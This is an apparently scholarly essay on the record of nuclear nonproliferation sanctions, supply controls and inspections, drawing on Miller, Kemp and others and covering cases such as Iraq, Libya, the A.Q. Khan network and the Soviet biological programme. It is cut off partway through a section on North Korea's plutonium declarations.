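Besides the pressure of treaty membership, governments considering a bomb have faced threats of American sanctions, which appear to have a poor record. In a review forum on Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*), Fuhrmann notes that by Miller's count American sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (14 per cent) once a weapons programme had begun. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

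Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this success rate is misleading. Laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops then had much to lose and were unlikely to start a weapons programme. Those that started one anyway either had little to lose or wanted the bomb enough to accept the losses. The United States therefore mostly imposes sanctions on the states they are least likely to stop. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging speed limits by the number of tickets police write, without counting the drivers who slowed down.

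On this theory, an imposed sanction should work mainly when it surprises its target. A government may have started its programme before the threat of sanctions was credible, or it may have expected only American sanctions and faced much broader ones. Miller places South Korea and Taiwan in the first group, and Iraq and, for a time, Iran in the second.

In Miller's worldwide sample covering 1950 to 2000, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after 1976. When he put NPT ratification and dependence into the same model, each was associated with lower odds of pursuit. He also points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT was already in force but the American laws were not. He finds that no state firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late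 1970s.

South Korea and Taiwan show how the pressure worked. Both launched weapons programmes and soon afterwards began to build nuclear power stations. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil, and wanted nuclear power to reduce that dependence. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands about its nuclear work. According to Miller, most said Taiwan had to agree, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Soon after the 1973 oil crisis, South Korea needed American fuel and equipment for its first nuclear plant. Canada also threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. The United States also threatened to withdraw aid and military protection from both governments. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

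These two cases count against the premise that a rule changes the conduct only of those willing to obey it. Both governments had already started on a bomb, and they stopped because the consequences of continuing had become too severe. But both were unusually vulnerable to pressure from Washington, and Miller acknowledges that friendly states that depend on Washington are easy cases for his theory. Stopping also did not rule out trying again. Hersman and Peters (2006), in *Nuclear U-Turns*, describe the two countries' nuclear ambitions as dormant for about two decades, and ask what might revive them.

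The effect of sanctions is hard to separate from the effects of other changes, because the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the main American laws all took effect in the 1970s. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's variable for the years after 1976 may capture some of the NPT's effect. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 would not help much, because the two periods overlap almost completely.

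Miller replies that supply controls should have affected every buyer, so they cannot explain why it was mainly America's friends that stopped launching nuclear weapons programmes. American protection also gave those friends less need for a bomb. But South Korea and Taiwan had that protection when they started their programmes, though Taiwan may have doubted that it would last.

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, observes that Miller mostly infers governments' beliefs from their actions. Taiwan, for example, might have taken early American threats seriously and carried on anyway, either because it expected to lose American support regardless or because it thought it could keep the work secret. In his response, Miller agrees that evidence from inside these governments would improve the account.

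The historian Jayita Sarkar objects that American policy was full of exceptions. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's help, so it tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme and gave the country military aid. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but maintains that it was much stricter than before 1964. In that earlier period, the United States had considered helping France build nuclear weapons. The Pakistani case shows that Washington has less leverage over a state that depends on it when it also depends on that state.

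The threat of punishment also gives a government no reason to comply if it expects to suffer either way, as Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). The simple inspection game assumes that a government that keeps its promise escapes punishment. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the 1991 war, but sanctions continued and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances, but eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its ruler. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions while Iran was still complying.

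North Korea is a less clear example. Its 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium programme for eight years. Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, but North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme. Miller gives no data on how other governments reacted to these four cases, but his warning follows from his theory, because the dependent states that sanctions deter best are also the ones that most need to believe restraint will protect them.

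### Help, trade and temptation

Supply controls are based on the idea that outside help makes a state more likely to get nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig tested this with data on "sensitive nuclear assistance", his term for transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Fuhrmann studied a much wider category, agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Miller reports that both found recipients more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. If the help caused this, refusing it should make a bomb less likely, even in a state that does not intend to obey the rules.

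Fuhrmann explains his result by arguing that civilian cooperation trains scientists and reduces the expected cost of a weapons programme. A crisis may then persuade a government to start a programme when it would not have started one from nothing. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to look for help, so some of the correlation may reflect its existing plans rather than the effect of the help.

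Miller's 2017 study examines the narrower question of whether nuclear power stations lead to bombs. He counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such a programme and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five started an energy programme before pursuing weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

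| Miller's measure | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the United States imposed sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

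Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised, which may be why the first row seems to support the usual fear that nuclear power leads to weapons. When Miller controlled for these differences, an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing a weapon by about 40 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven in the same model. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was negative, though again too weak to distinguish from no effect. Miller concedes that weapons programmes are so rare that his tests could miss a moderate effect.

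He suggests that two political disadvantages cancel out the technical advantage. One is that reactors, foreign contracts and inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch, which may be why American analysts underestimated fewer of these weapons programmes. But they were hardly more accurate. The figures in the table imply that they were right about 37 per cent of the time when a country had an energy programme and 33 per cent when it did not. Most of the change was from underestimates to overestimates. An energy programme seems to make a country look more suspicious without making its intentions much clearer. The data include only declassified American assessments, which may not be typical.

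The other disadvantage is dependence on foreign fuel. In 2017, 31 countries generated nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that buys its fuel from them risks losing much of its electricity if it is caught building a bomb.

Sweden is one of Miller's examples. In the late 1940s it set up a nuclear energy programme partly to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product. Its power reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had found that a different type of reactor was cheaper, but it needed enriched uranium from the United States, which came with American inspections. Miller considers this dependence an important reason Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb, though not the only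 one.

These findings are compatible with Kroenig's, because he studied the technologies that bring a state closest to a bomb, while Miller studied power reactors. Fuhrmann's results are harder to compare because his data include research reactors and many agreements that were never carried out. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. The studies give some support to a policy that the United States has pressed on other suppliers since the 1970s, to sell reactors and fuel but guard enrichment and reprocessing closely, since a state that buys reactors and fuel risks losing that supply if it seeks a bomb. The NPT does not make this distinction, because the peaceful technology to which it entitles members can include enrichment and reprocessing plants.

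That leverage is weaker against a government willing to go without nuclear trade or to build what it needs itself. France chose reactors that could make plutonium without foreign supplies. South Africa, India and Pakistan used their energy programmes to justify building plants that later made material for bombs. A state can also avoid the scrutiny by having no energy programme. Scott Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that even a country with modest technical skills could build an enrichment plant in secret.

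Miller doubts that supply controls do much without the threat of sanctions. But he notes that America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, and that there are no clear cases of European governments doing so afterwards. He credits American pressure and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with this change, which suggests that supply controls may also depend on someone policing the suppliers.

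### Too few determined states to count

Most of this evidence concerns states that might have sought a bomb and did not. Much less of it concerns governments that keep going after others have threatened, sanctioned or cut them off. Miller's data contain only 17 weapons programmes since 1954, of which seven produced a weapon. The success rate was 38 per cent (3 of 8) for countries without a nuclear energy programme and 44 per cent (4 of 9) for countries with one. These figures treat North Korea as having no energy programme, although it briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s. If it is counted as having one, the rates become 29 per cent without a programme and 50 per cent with one. One debatable case can therefore make a small difference much larger, although neither difference is statistically significant.

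With so few cases, researchers can also easily find patterns that do not last. Miller cites Mark Bell's review of more than thirty factors that earlier studies had linked to proliferation at a statistically significant level. That is about twice the number of weapons programmes in Miller's data. Statistical studies of the bombing of nuclear sites face a similar shortage of cases.

North Korea shows how poorly such patterns can predict whether a determined state will build a bomb. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) tested whether existing theories would have predicted its success. Theories based on its security, its access to technology and foreign suppliers, or its type of government did badly. Those based on its attitude to the world economy and the United States did better, but still left much unexplained. North Korea had little trade or aid to lose, so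 Miller's theory of sanctions can explain why American threats did not deter it, but not how it managed to build a bomb.

Of the seven states in Miller's data that acquired nuclear weapons, only North Korea had joined the NPT and broken its rules. France, China and Israel acquired theirs before the treaty came into force, and India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs outside it. CSIS names five members that tried to cheat: Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Only North Korea succeeded, which gives a success rate of 20 per cent. Even if the five were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 72 per cent.

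## What the histories of secret weapons programmes show

The five treaty members that cheated are too few for statistics, but some of their programmes left records detailed enough to follow year by year. Historians can compare an official's promised deadline for a bomb with what the programme had built by then, or the equipment a government paid for with what it managed to assemble. These comparisons can show how much secrecy and supply controls delayed a programme, raised its costs and lowered the quality of its work.

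The best records of secret weapons programmes come from Iraq. American forces captured many of the government's files in 2003, including Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes much new research based on these archives. For other programmes, historians rely more on defectors and on investigators who searched the sites after a war or a change of policy.

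All these sources can mislead. Tapes record only what officials dared to tell a dictator. Defectors may exaggerate, and one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories that American officials cited before the 2003 war. Programme staff have often destroyed papers by the time investigators arrive. Historians also have to guess how a programme would have gone without controls, usually from what happened after a supplier refused to sell or an official decided a purchase was too risky.

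### Iraq's programme under safeguards

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards on its reactors. In 1979, the year he became president, Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to explore building a nuclear weapon. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) uses captured records to show that fear of discovery shaped the programme. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam told the scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. That ruled out making plutonium and enriching uranium with centrifuges on a large scale.

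The scientists tried several other ways to enrich uranium. The most successful was an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, which they first used to separate isotopes in January 1986. In 1985 a senior official had promised Saddam that the programme would meet its goals by 1990, but it did not. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in six months, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

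The programme was slow, but Iraq hid it well. Israeli intelligence first heard of the secret enrichment work in 1989, and the United States discovered its extent only after the war. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Its inspectors checked declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre while a group there worked on a bomb.

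Iraq also evaded export controls through an illicit procurement network in Europe, according to Pauly. He reports that two historians of the programme, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, think Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. If they are right, the peacetime regime was delaying an Iraqi bomb but would not have prevented one. By 1990 Iraq also had chemical and biological weapons, despite the rules of the time.

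### What sanctions and inspections ended

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its longer-range missiles, and made lifting sanctions conditional on cooperation with inspectors. Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war, so the pressure was severe. The rules were also stricter than the NPT's. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, notes that Iraq was the only country forbidden to possess separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

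Saddam's first reaction was to restart work on centrifuges, but he changed his mind when he saw that defiance could bring another attack. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved their destruction. Kamil persuaded Saddam to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi engineers stripped their centrifuge laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, first thought these deceptions were meant to preserve it. By 1993 he had concluded that inspectors had removed most of the machinery and there was little left to preserve.

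Iraq kept its biological programme hidden for longer. In July 1995 it admitted that the programme had existed but denied having put any agent into weapons. Kamil fled to Jordan the next month and told inspectors about missile warheads filled with biological agents. Iraqi officials then packed hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted to inspectors to look there. A CIA review in 2004 concluded that this was a clumsy but genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment ended in 1995. In 1996 UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam, Iraq's main plant for making biological agents.

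After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq for banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw three main findings from its report: Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The third finding is less certain, because the group found no written plan and inferred Saddam's intentions largely from interviews with captured officials.

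Even so, Saddam would not have disarmed willingly, and he went without these weapons for at least seven years, about four of them with no inspectors in Iraq. This is strong evidence against the claim that rule-breakers get the weapon anyway, but the circumstances were unusual. Bombing had already wrecked much of Iraq's weapons industry, and few control regimes can rely on a military defeat followed by a near-total embargo. Iraqi civilians also suffered greatly under the sanctions. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* describes how Saddam's government publicised their suffering to divide the United States from its partners.

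### Why a disarmed Iraq obstructed inspectors

Iraq's behaviour after 1995 is harder to understand, because it had no weapons to hide yet blocked inspectors from some sites, stopped cooperating in 1998 and could not persuade the United States that it had disarmed. Pauly thinks Saddam expected punishment whatever he did. In one recorded meeting, Saddam described the choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American policy gave him good reason to think so. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official policy. Pauly found no new evidence in the captured records for a common postwar explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons.

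Iraq also gained little from being honest. When it disclosed more after Kamil's defection, American analysts took the new material as proof of how well it had lied before. Iraqi officials had feared this reaction. Pauly finds that they usually admitted only what they believed inspectors already knew.

Coe and Vaynman emphasise Saddam's personal safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams, and it reportedly used inspectors' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The agency that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites connected with that agency. Inspectors could not examine the agency's files on weapons without learning how to reach the president, which made this an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security.

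Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Saddam had trouble controlling his officials. Both further admissions and denial made an end to sanctions unlikely, and subordinates feared that saying too much would anger him. The Belfer Center's summary of her research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, notes that officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

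The explanations fit different periods. In September 1991, Iraqis surrounded inspectors in a car park to stop them leaving with documents about the nuclear weapons programme, so Iraq did have something to hide then. Fear of a coup better explains the disputes over palaces later in the decade. By 1998 Saddam had to assure his own advisers that nothing remained, "not even one screw". If some of them doubted it, foreign analysts had little chance of being certain. Although the inspections had helped to disarm Iraq, the United States concluded in 2002 that it was still pursuing these weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion was based almost entirely on presumption.

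### Pakistan's buyer becomes a seller

In October 1990 a middleman told Iraqi intelligence that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan would sell Iraq bomb designs and help with enrichment. The memo recording the offer was among the papers on Kamil's farm. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and advised asking for a sample, but they later told inspectors that none arrived. War began three months after the offer, so there may not have been time. Like Iraq, any illegal buyer would find it hard to check whether a seller is honest or works for an intelligence agency.

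Khan's network began by buying for Pakistan. He took centrifuge secrets from Europe in the 1970s and used them to set up a procurement operation there. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) explain in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges or nuclear weapons without extensive foreign help. The same suppliers and middlemen could serve other customers. Iran became the first major one in 1987, when it received centrifuge designs and samples that let it skip many difficult steps of research. In the mid-1990s it also received two containers of P1 centrifuges, an older model that Pakistan was replacing with the better P2.

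North Korea appears to have given Pakistan missile technology as part payment for centrifuge designs and parts. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes this barter deal and warns that developing countries could increasingly trade such skills among themselves until advanced countries' export controls became irrelevant.

The network never became that independent. Albright and Hinderstein found that in 2006 Pakistan itself still needed foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments. Most of the machine tools and other equipment for the network's planned centrifuge workshop in Libya came from or through Europe. But some of these goods were not on the control lists, so better enforcement of existing rules would not have stopped every purchase.

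Governments knew about Khan long before they stopped him, so for years the main failure was in enforcement. Western intelligence agencies had watched him since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had signs that he was helping Iran and North Korea. The United States knew only part of what he was doing and had other priorities in Pakistan, whose government denied the accusations. Khan controlled the plants that made material for Pakistan's bombs, so his government was reluctant to move against him.

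### What Libya bought

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer, and its purchases are the best documented. Muammar Qaddafi took power in 1969 and began looking for a bomb the next year. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly's chapter on Libya, he first tried to buy one outright from China, then from Pakistan and India, and all three refused. Libya gave Pakistan's programme between $100 million and $500 million in the 1970s in return for "full access", but seems to have received only some training.

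Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union made that a condition of supplying a research reactor, but Libya kept seeking a bomb. It imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate and declared only 1,000 to the IAEA.

Suppliers' refusals repeatedly hindered Libya's nuclear programme. The United States, France and China turned down requests for reactors, and American pressure ended deals with Argentina and Belgium for equipment to process plutonium and uranium. A Japanese supplier sold Libya a uranium conversion plant, but the parts arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and the Libyans did not assemble it until 1998. An IAEA mission had earlier found expensive equipment idle because Libya had too few trained people to use it.

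In 1997 Libya turned to Khan for help on a larger scale.

| What Libya ordered | What it had by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|
| 20 complete P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more | The complete machines and most of the parts; a group of nine had run in tests without uranium |
| 10,000 P2 centrifuges | Two samples, one of them unusable with uranium gas, and many parts but no rotor tubes |
| A workshop to make more centrifuges | Most of the equipment |
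| A bomb design | Nearly all the drawings for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966 |

Pauly puts the price of Libya's P2 plant at $100 million to $200 million. Each machine had about a hundred different parts, so the order came to roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The warhead was too large for Libya's missiles.

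Historians disagree about how close Libya came to building a nuclear weapon. Pauly quotes Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials and considers the project more "a plan than a program". Pauly thinks this understates it, because Libya kept spending heavily and its leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a bomb. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have been making significant amounts of weapons-grade uranium before 2010 if the network had kept helping. These judgements are compatible if the programme depended almost entirely on Khan. Libya had failed on its own for three decades, but a supplier willing to deliver and support a whole plant might have made up for the country's lack of engineers.

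### The seizure and the disarmament

In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to an Italian port. Five of its containers held centrifuge equipment labelled "used machine parts". Libya had been holding secret talks with the American and British governments since March while denying that it had a nuclear weapons programme. The two governments kept the seizure quiet, showed Libyan officials the evidence, and in November played them a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of the Libyan programme. Libya then admitted that it had been seeking nuclear weapons, handed over the warhead drawings and announced on 19 December that it would disarm.

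Vice President Dick Cheney credited the fall of Saddam, whom American troops had captured five days earlier, for Libya's decision. Pauly found that the capture nearly ended the deal, because Qaddafi feared he would be next and asked for new assurances. American threats had grown after the attacks of September 2001, but Libya had responded by spending more on its programme. Pauly argues that Libya changed course in 2003 mainly because the two governments handled the evidence privately, which persuaded Qaddafi that they wanted a deal rather than an excuse for war. He relies mainly on what Qaddafi's son said afterwards, and the son had an interest in presenting the decision as a voluntary agreement between friends. Decades of sanctions had also cut Libya's oil production to half its peak, so the threats, the economic damage and the assurances probably all mattered.

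Libya's disarmament revealed how much other countries had missed. Israeli intelligence learned of Khan's smuggling network only when the United States told it in 2002, and the extent of Libya's programme still came as a shock. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* counts more than 4,000 centrifuges among the equipment flown out of the country. Most must have been incomplete if Albright and Hinderstein are right that the P2 centrifuges Libya ordered lacked rotors. Libya also destroyed about 3,000 chemical munitions, so it had obtained a simpler banned weapon even though it failed to make a nuclear one.

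The evidence from Libya led to Khan's arrest in February 2004. Pakistan gave him a conditional pardon, and by 2006 it had prosecuted none of the Pakistanis detained after the scandal.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest known case for premise 3, that rules shift power towards those who break them, because the Soviet Union broke a ban that its main rival was keeping. Iraq and Libya also cheated, but they could not have matched the great powers' arsenals by doing so.

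President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, but during those years it began to expand its own programme greatly. A new organisation, Biopreparat, ran institutes that made vaccines and drugs as a cover for weapons work, while the army kept separate laboratories. By the late 1980s the whole programme may have employed about 60,000 people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

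The convention had no inspectors to look for any of this. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. No government took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the programme's true scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation.

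Both of the argument's premises hold here. The Soviet Union did not change its conduct, and it obtained the weapons in quantity while the United States had none. But the weapons may not have given it much usable power. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state gains bargaining power by revealing a new weapon. The Soviet Union could not do this without admitting that it had broken the treaty, so it could not use the weapons to frighten an opponent or win a concession in peacetime.

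The Soviet biological weapons might have been useful in a war. Western troops and civilians had little protection against many of the agents, and a strain resistant to antibiotics would have made treatment harder. But germs take days to act, their effect depends on the weather, and a large attack would have risked nuclear retaliation. Nixon's government had given up its biological weapons partly because it thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The United States was therefore observing a ban on weapons it valued little, and Soviet cheating harmed it less than it would have harmed a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

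The programme was also hard to run. Alibek took charge of a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in 1983 and, by his account, needed about four years to produce an improved version of a weapon the army already had. He wrote that the plant could make 300 tonnes in ten months if the country mobilised for war. It never had to do so, and Alibek was a defector whose reputation depended partly on the size of the threat. He also said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was still making biological weapons in secret. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

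### How hard it is to build centrifuges

Libya failed to enrich uranium, but many other countries found it much easier. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* recounts how the United States began trying in the 1950s to keep centrifuge technology from other countries. American experts estimated at the time that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country to build a centrifuge plant, and would struggle to keep it completely secret, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

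In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, argues that such a country no longer needs the help. He studied the centrifuge programmes of some twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. He found that today's supply controls would not have stopped them.

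*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of a small plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, while Acton's estimate was at least a few hundred million dollars. Some of that gap may come from differences in the size of the plant and in what each of them counts. At the price Libya agreed to pay Khan, the capacity to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year would have cost at most $20 million, close to Kemp's figure. But Libya spent far more than that over three decades and never enriched enough uranium for a bomb.

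Other evidence suggests that building a nuclear bomb has become harder. The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared attempts to get nuclear weapons before and after 1970, and an ISSF roundtable on his book summarises the results. All seven states that tried between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, taking seven years on average. Since 1970, only three of ten have succeeded, and the average time has risen to 17 years. If the ten successes had been spread at random across the 17 attempts, the chance of all seven early states succeeding would have been about 1 in 160.

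So the decline is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The NPT and most supply controls date from the same period, but the early states also included the leading industrial powers, while the later ones included Libya. Hymans mainly blames management, arguing that projects fail when leaders do not let scientists and engineers run their work efficiently.

Kemp counts working centrifuges and Hymans counts bombs, so they disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Kemp agrees that organisation is the hard part. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own politics, bureaucracy and culture, and says that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, adds that Kemp still sees some value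 in controls, because they force a state to develop the technology itself, spend time fixing faults and perhaps settle for less efficient machines.

Controls that add work therefore do the most harm to programmes that are already badly run. Libya and Iraq, two of the five NPT members that CSIS lists as cheats, had such programmes, so controls may have been more effective against actual rule-breakers than Kemp's account of the average country suggests. Controls are less effective against a well-run programme. Pakistan had weak industry and depended on foreign suppliers, yet Khan's procurement network got it what it needed.

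### Programmes that nobody found

Histories of secret programmes mostly cover states that lost a war, collapsed or chose to confess. Historians can listen to Saddam's meetings because American troops captured the tapes. The governments of Pakistan and North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, still keep their files closed. Failures are therefore overrepresented among the best-documented nuclear programmes, and historians may overestimate how often controls stop a determined government.

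Some successful programmes may also remain unknown. South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the NPT, and its government confirmed their existence only in 1993, after it had dismantled them. In Libya, American and IAEA officials had verified disarmament that Ploughshares calls "almost complete", but in 2011, after Qaddafi's fall, the new authorities declared chemical weapons that his government had kept back. A secret biological programme could be even harder to find, because it can use small buildings and the same equipment used to make vaccines.

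Other missing cases would make controls look better if they could be counted. An official may have asked the price of centrifuge parts, learned that sellers were being watched and dropped the idea, leaving no record for historians. Even the known cases are hard to count. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts nine NPT members known or suspected of secret nuclear activities after joining, while CSIS counts five. The success rate among states that cheated depends partly on which of these suspects had decided to build a bomb.

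## What inspections found and what happened next

Since missing Iraq's nuclear weapons work in the 1980s, the IAEA has gained wider powers, and inspectors have helped expose violations in North Korea, Iran and Syria. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, Syria went on using chemical weapons, and inspectors have lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

### How safeguards work

Inspectors audit the nuclear material that a state declares, and use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which the agency can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates "conversion times", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. These estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops,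 practised with substitute materials and made every other component.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, in unused chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

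Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time for governments to react. For highly enriched uranium, this normally means checking every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Even monthly checks may be too slow, because a fully prepared state that took the material the day after a visit could have bomb parts before the next one.

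The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, and Moore considers the agency already chronically underfunded.

Accounting is meant to detect a state diverting small amounts of nuclear material over a year, but it is less reliable at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras, seals and their knowledge of the plant's design.

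None of this helps if a state makes its material in a plant it never declared. The IAEA acknowledged that Iraq and then North Korea had shown that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material. In 1997 its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that inspectors can ask to visit any location at 24 hours' notice, and some parts of declared sites at two hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, which may contain uranium particles that show whether someone has enriched uranium nearby.

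The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use only if the state has the protocol in force. For other states, it can conclude this only about the material they declared.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued decades before Acton that detection deters cheating only if governments fear what follows. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) covers four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further. In January 1961 he asked in Foreign Affairs, "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls this the fundamental question about compliance in arms control.

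*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes between detecting a significant violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. Inspectors are responsible for much of the first two, and governments and the UN Security Council are responsible for the response. People who say that inspections failed in North Korea often mean that the response failed.

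### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon reprocessing plant to check this.

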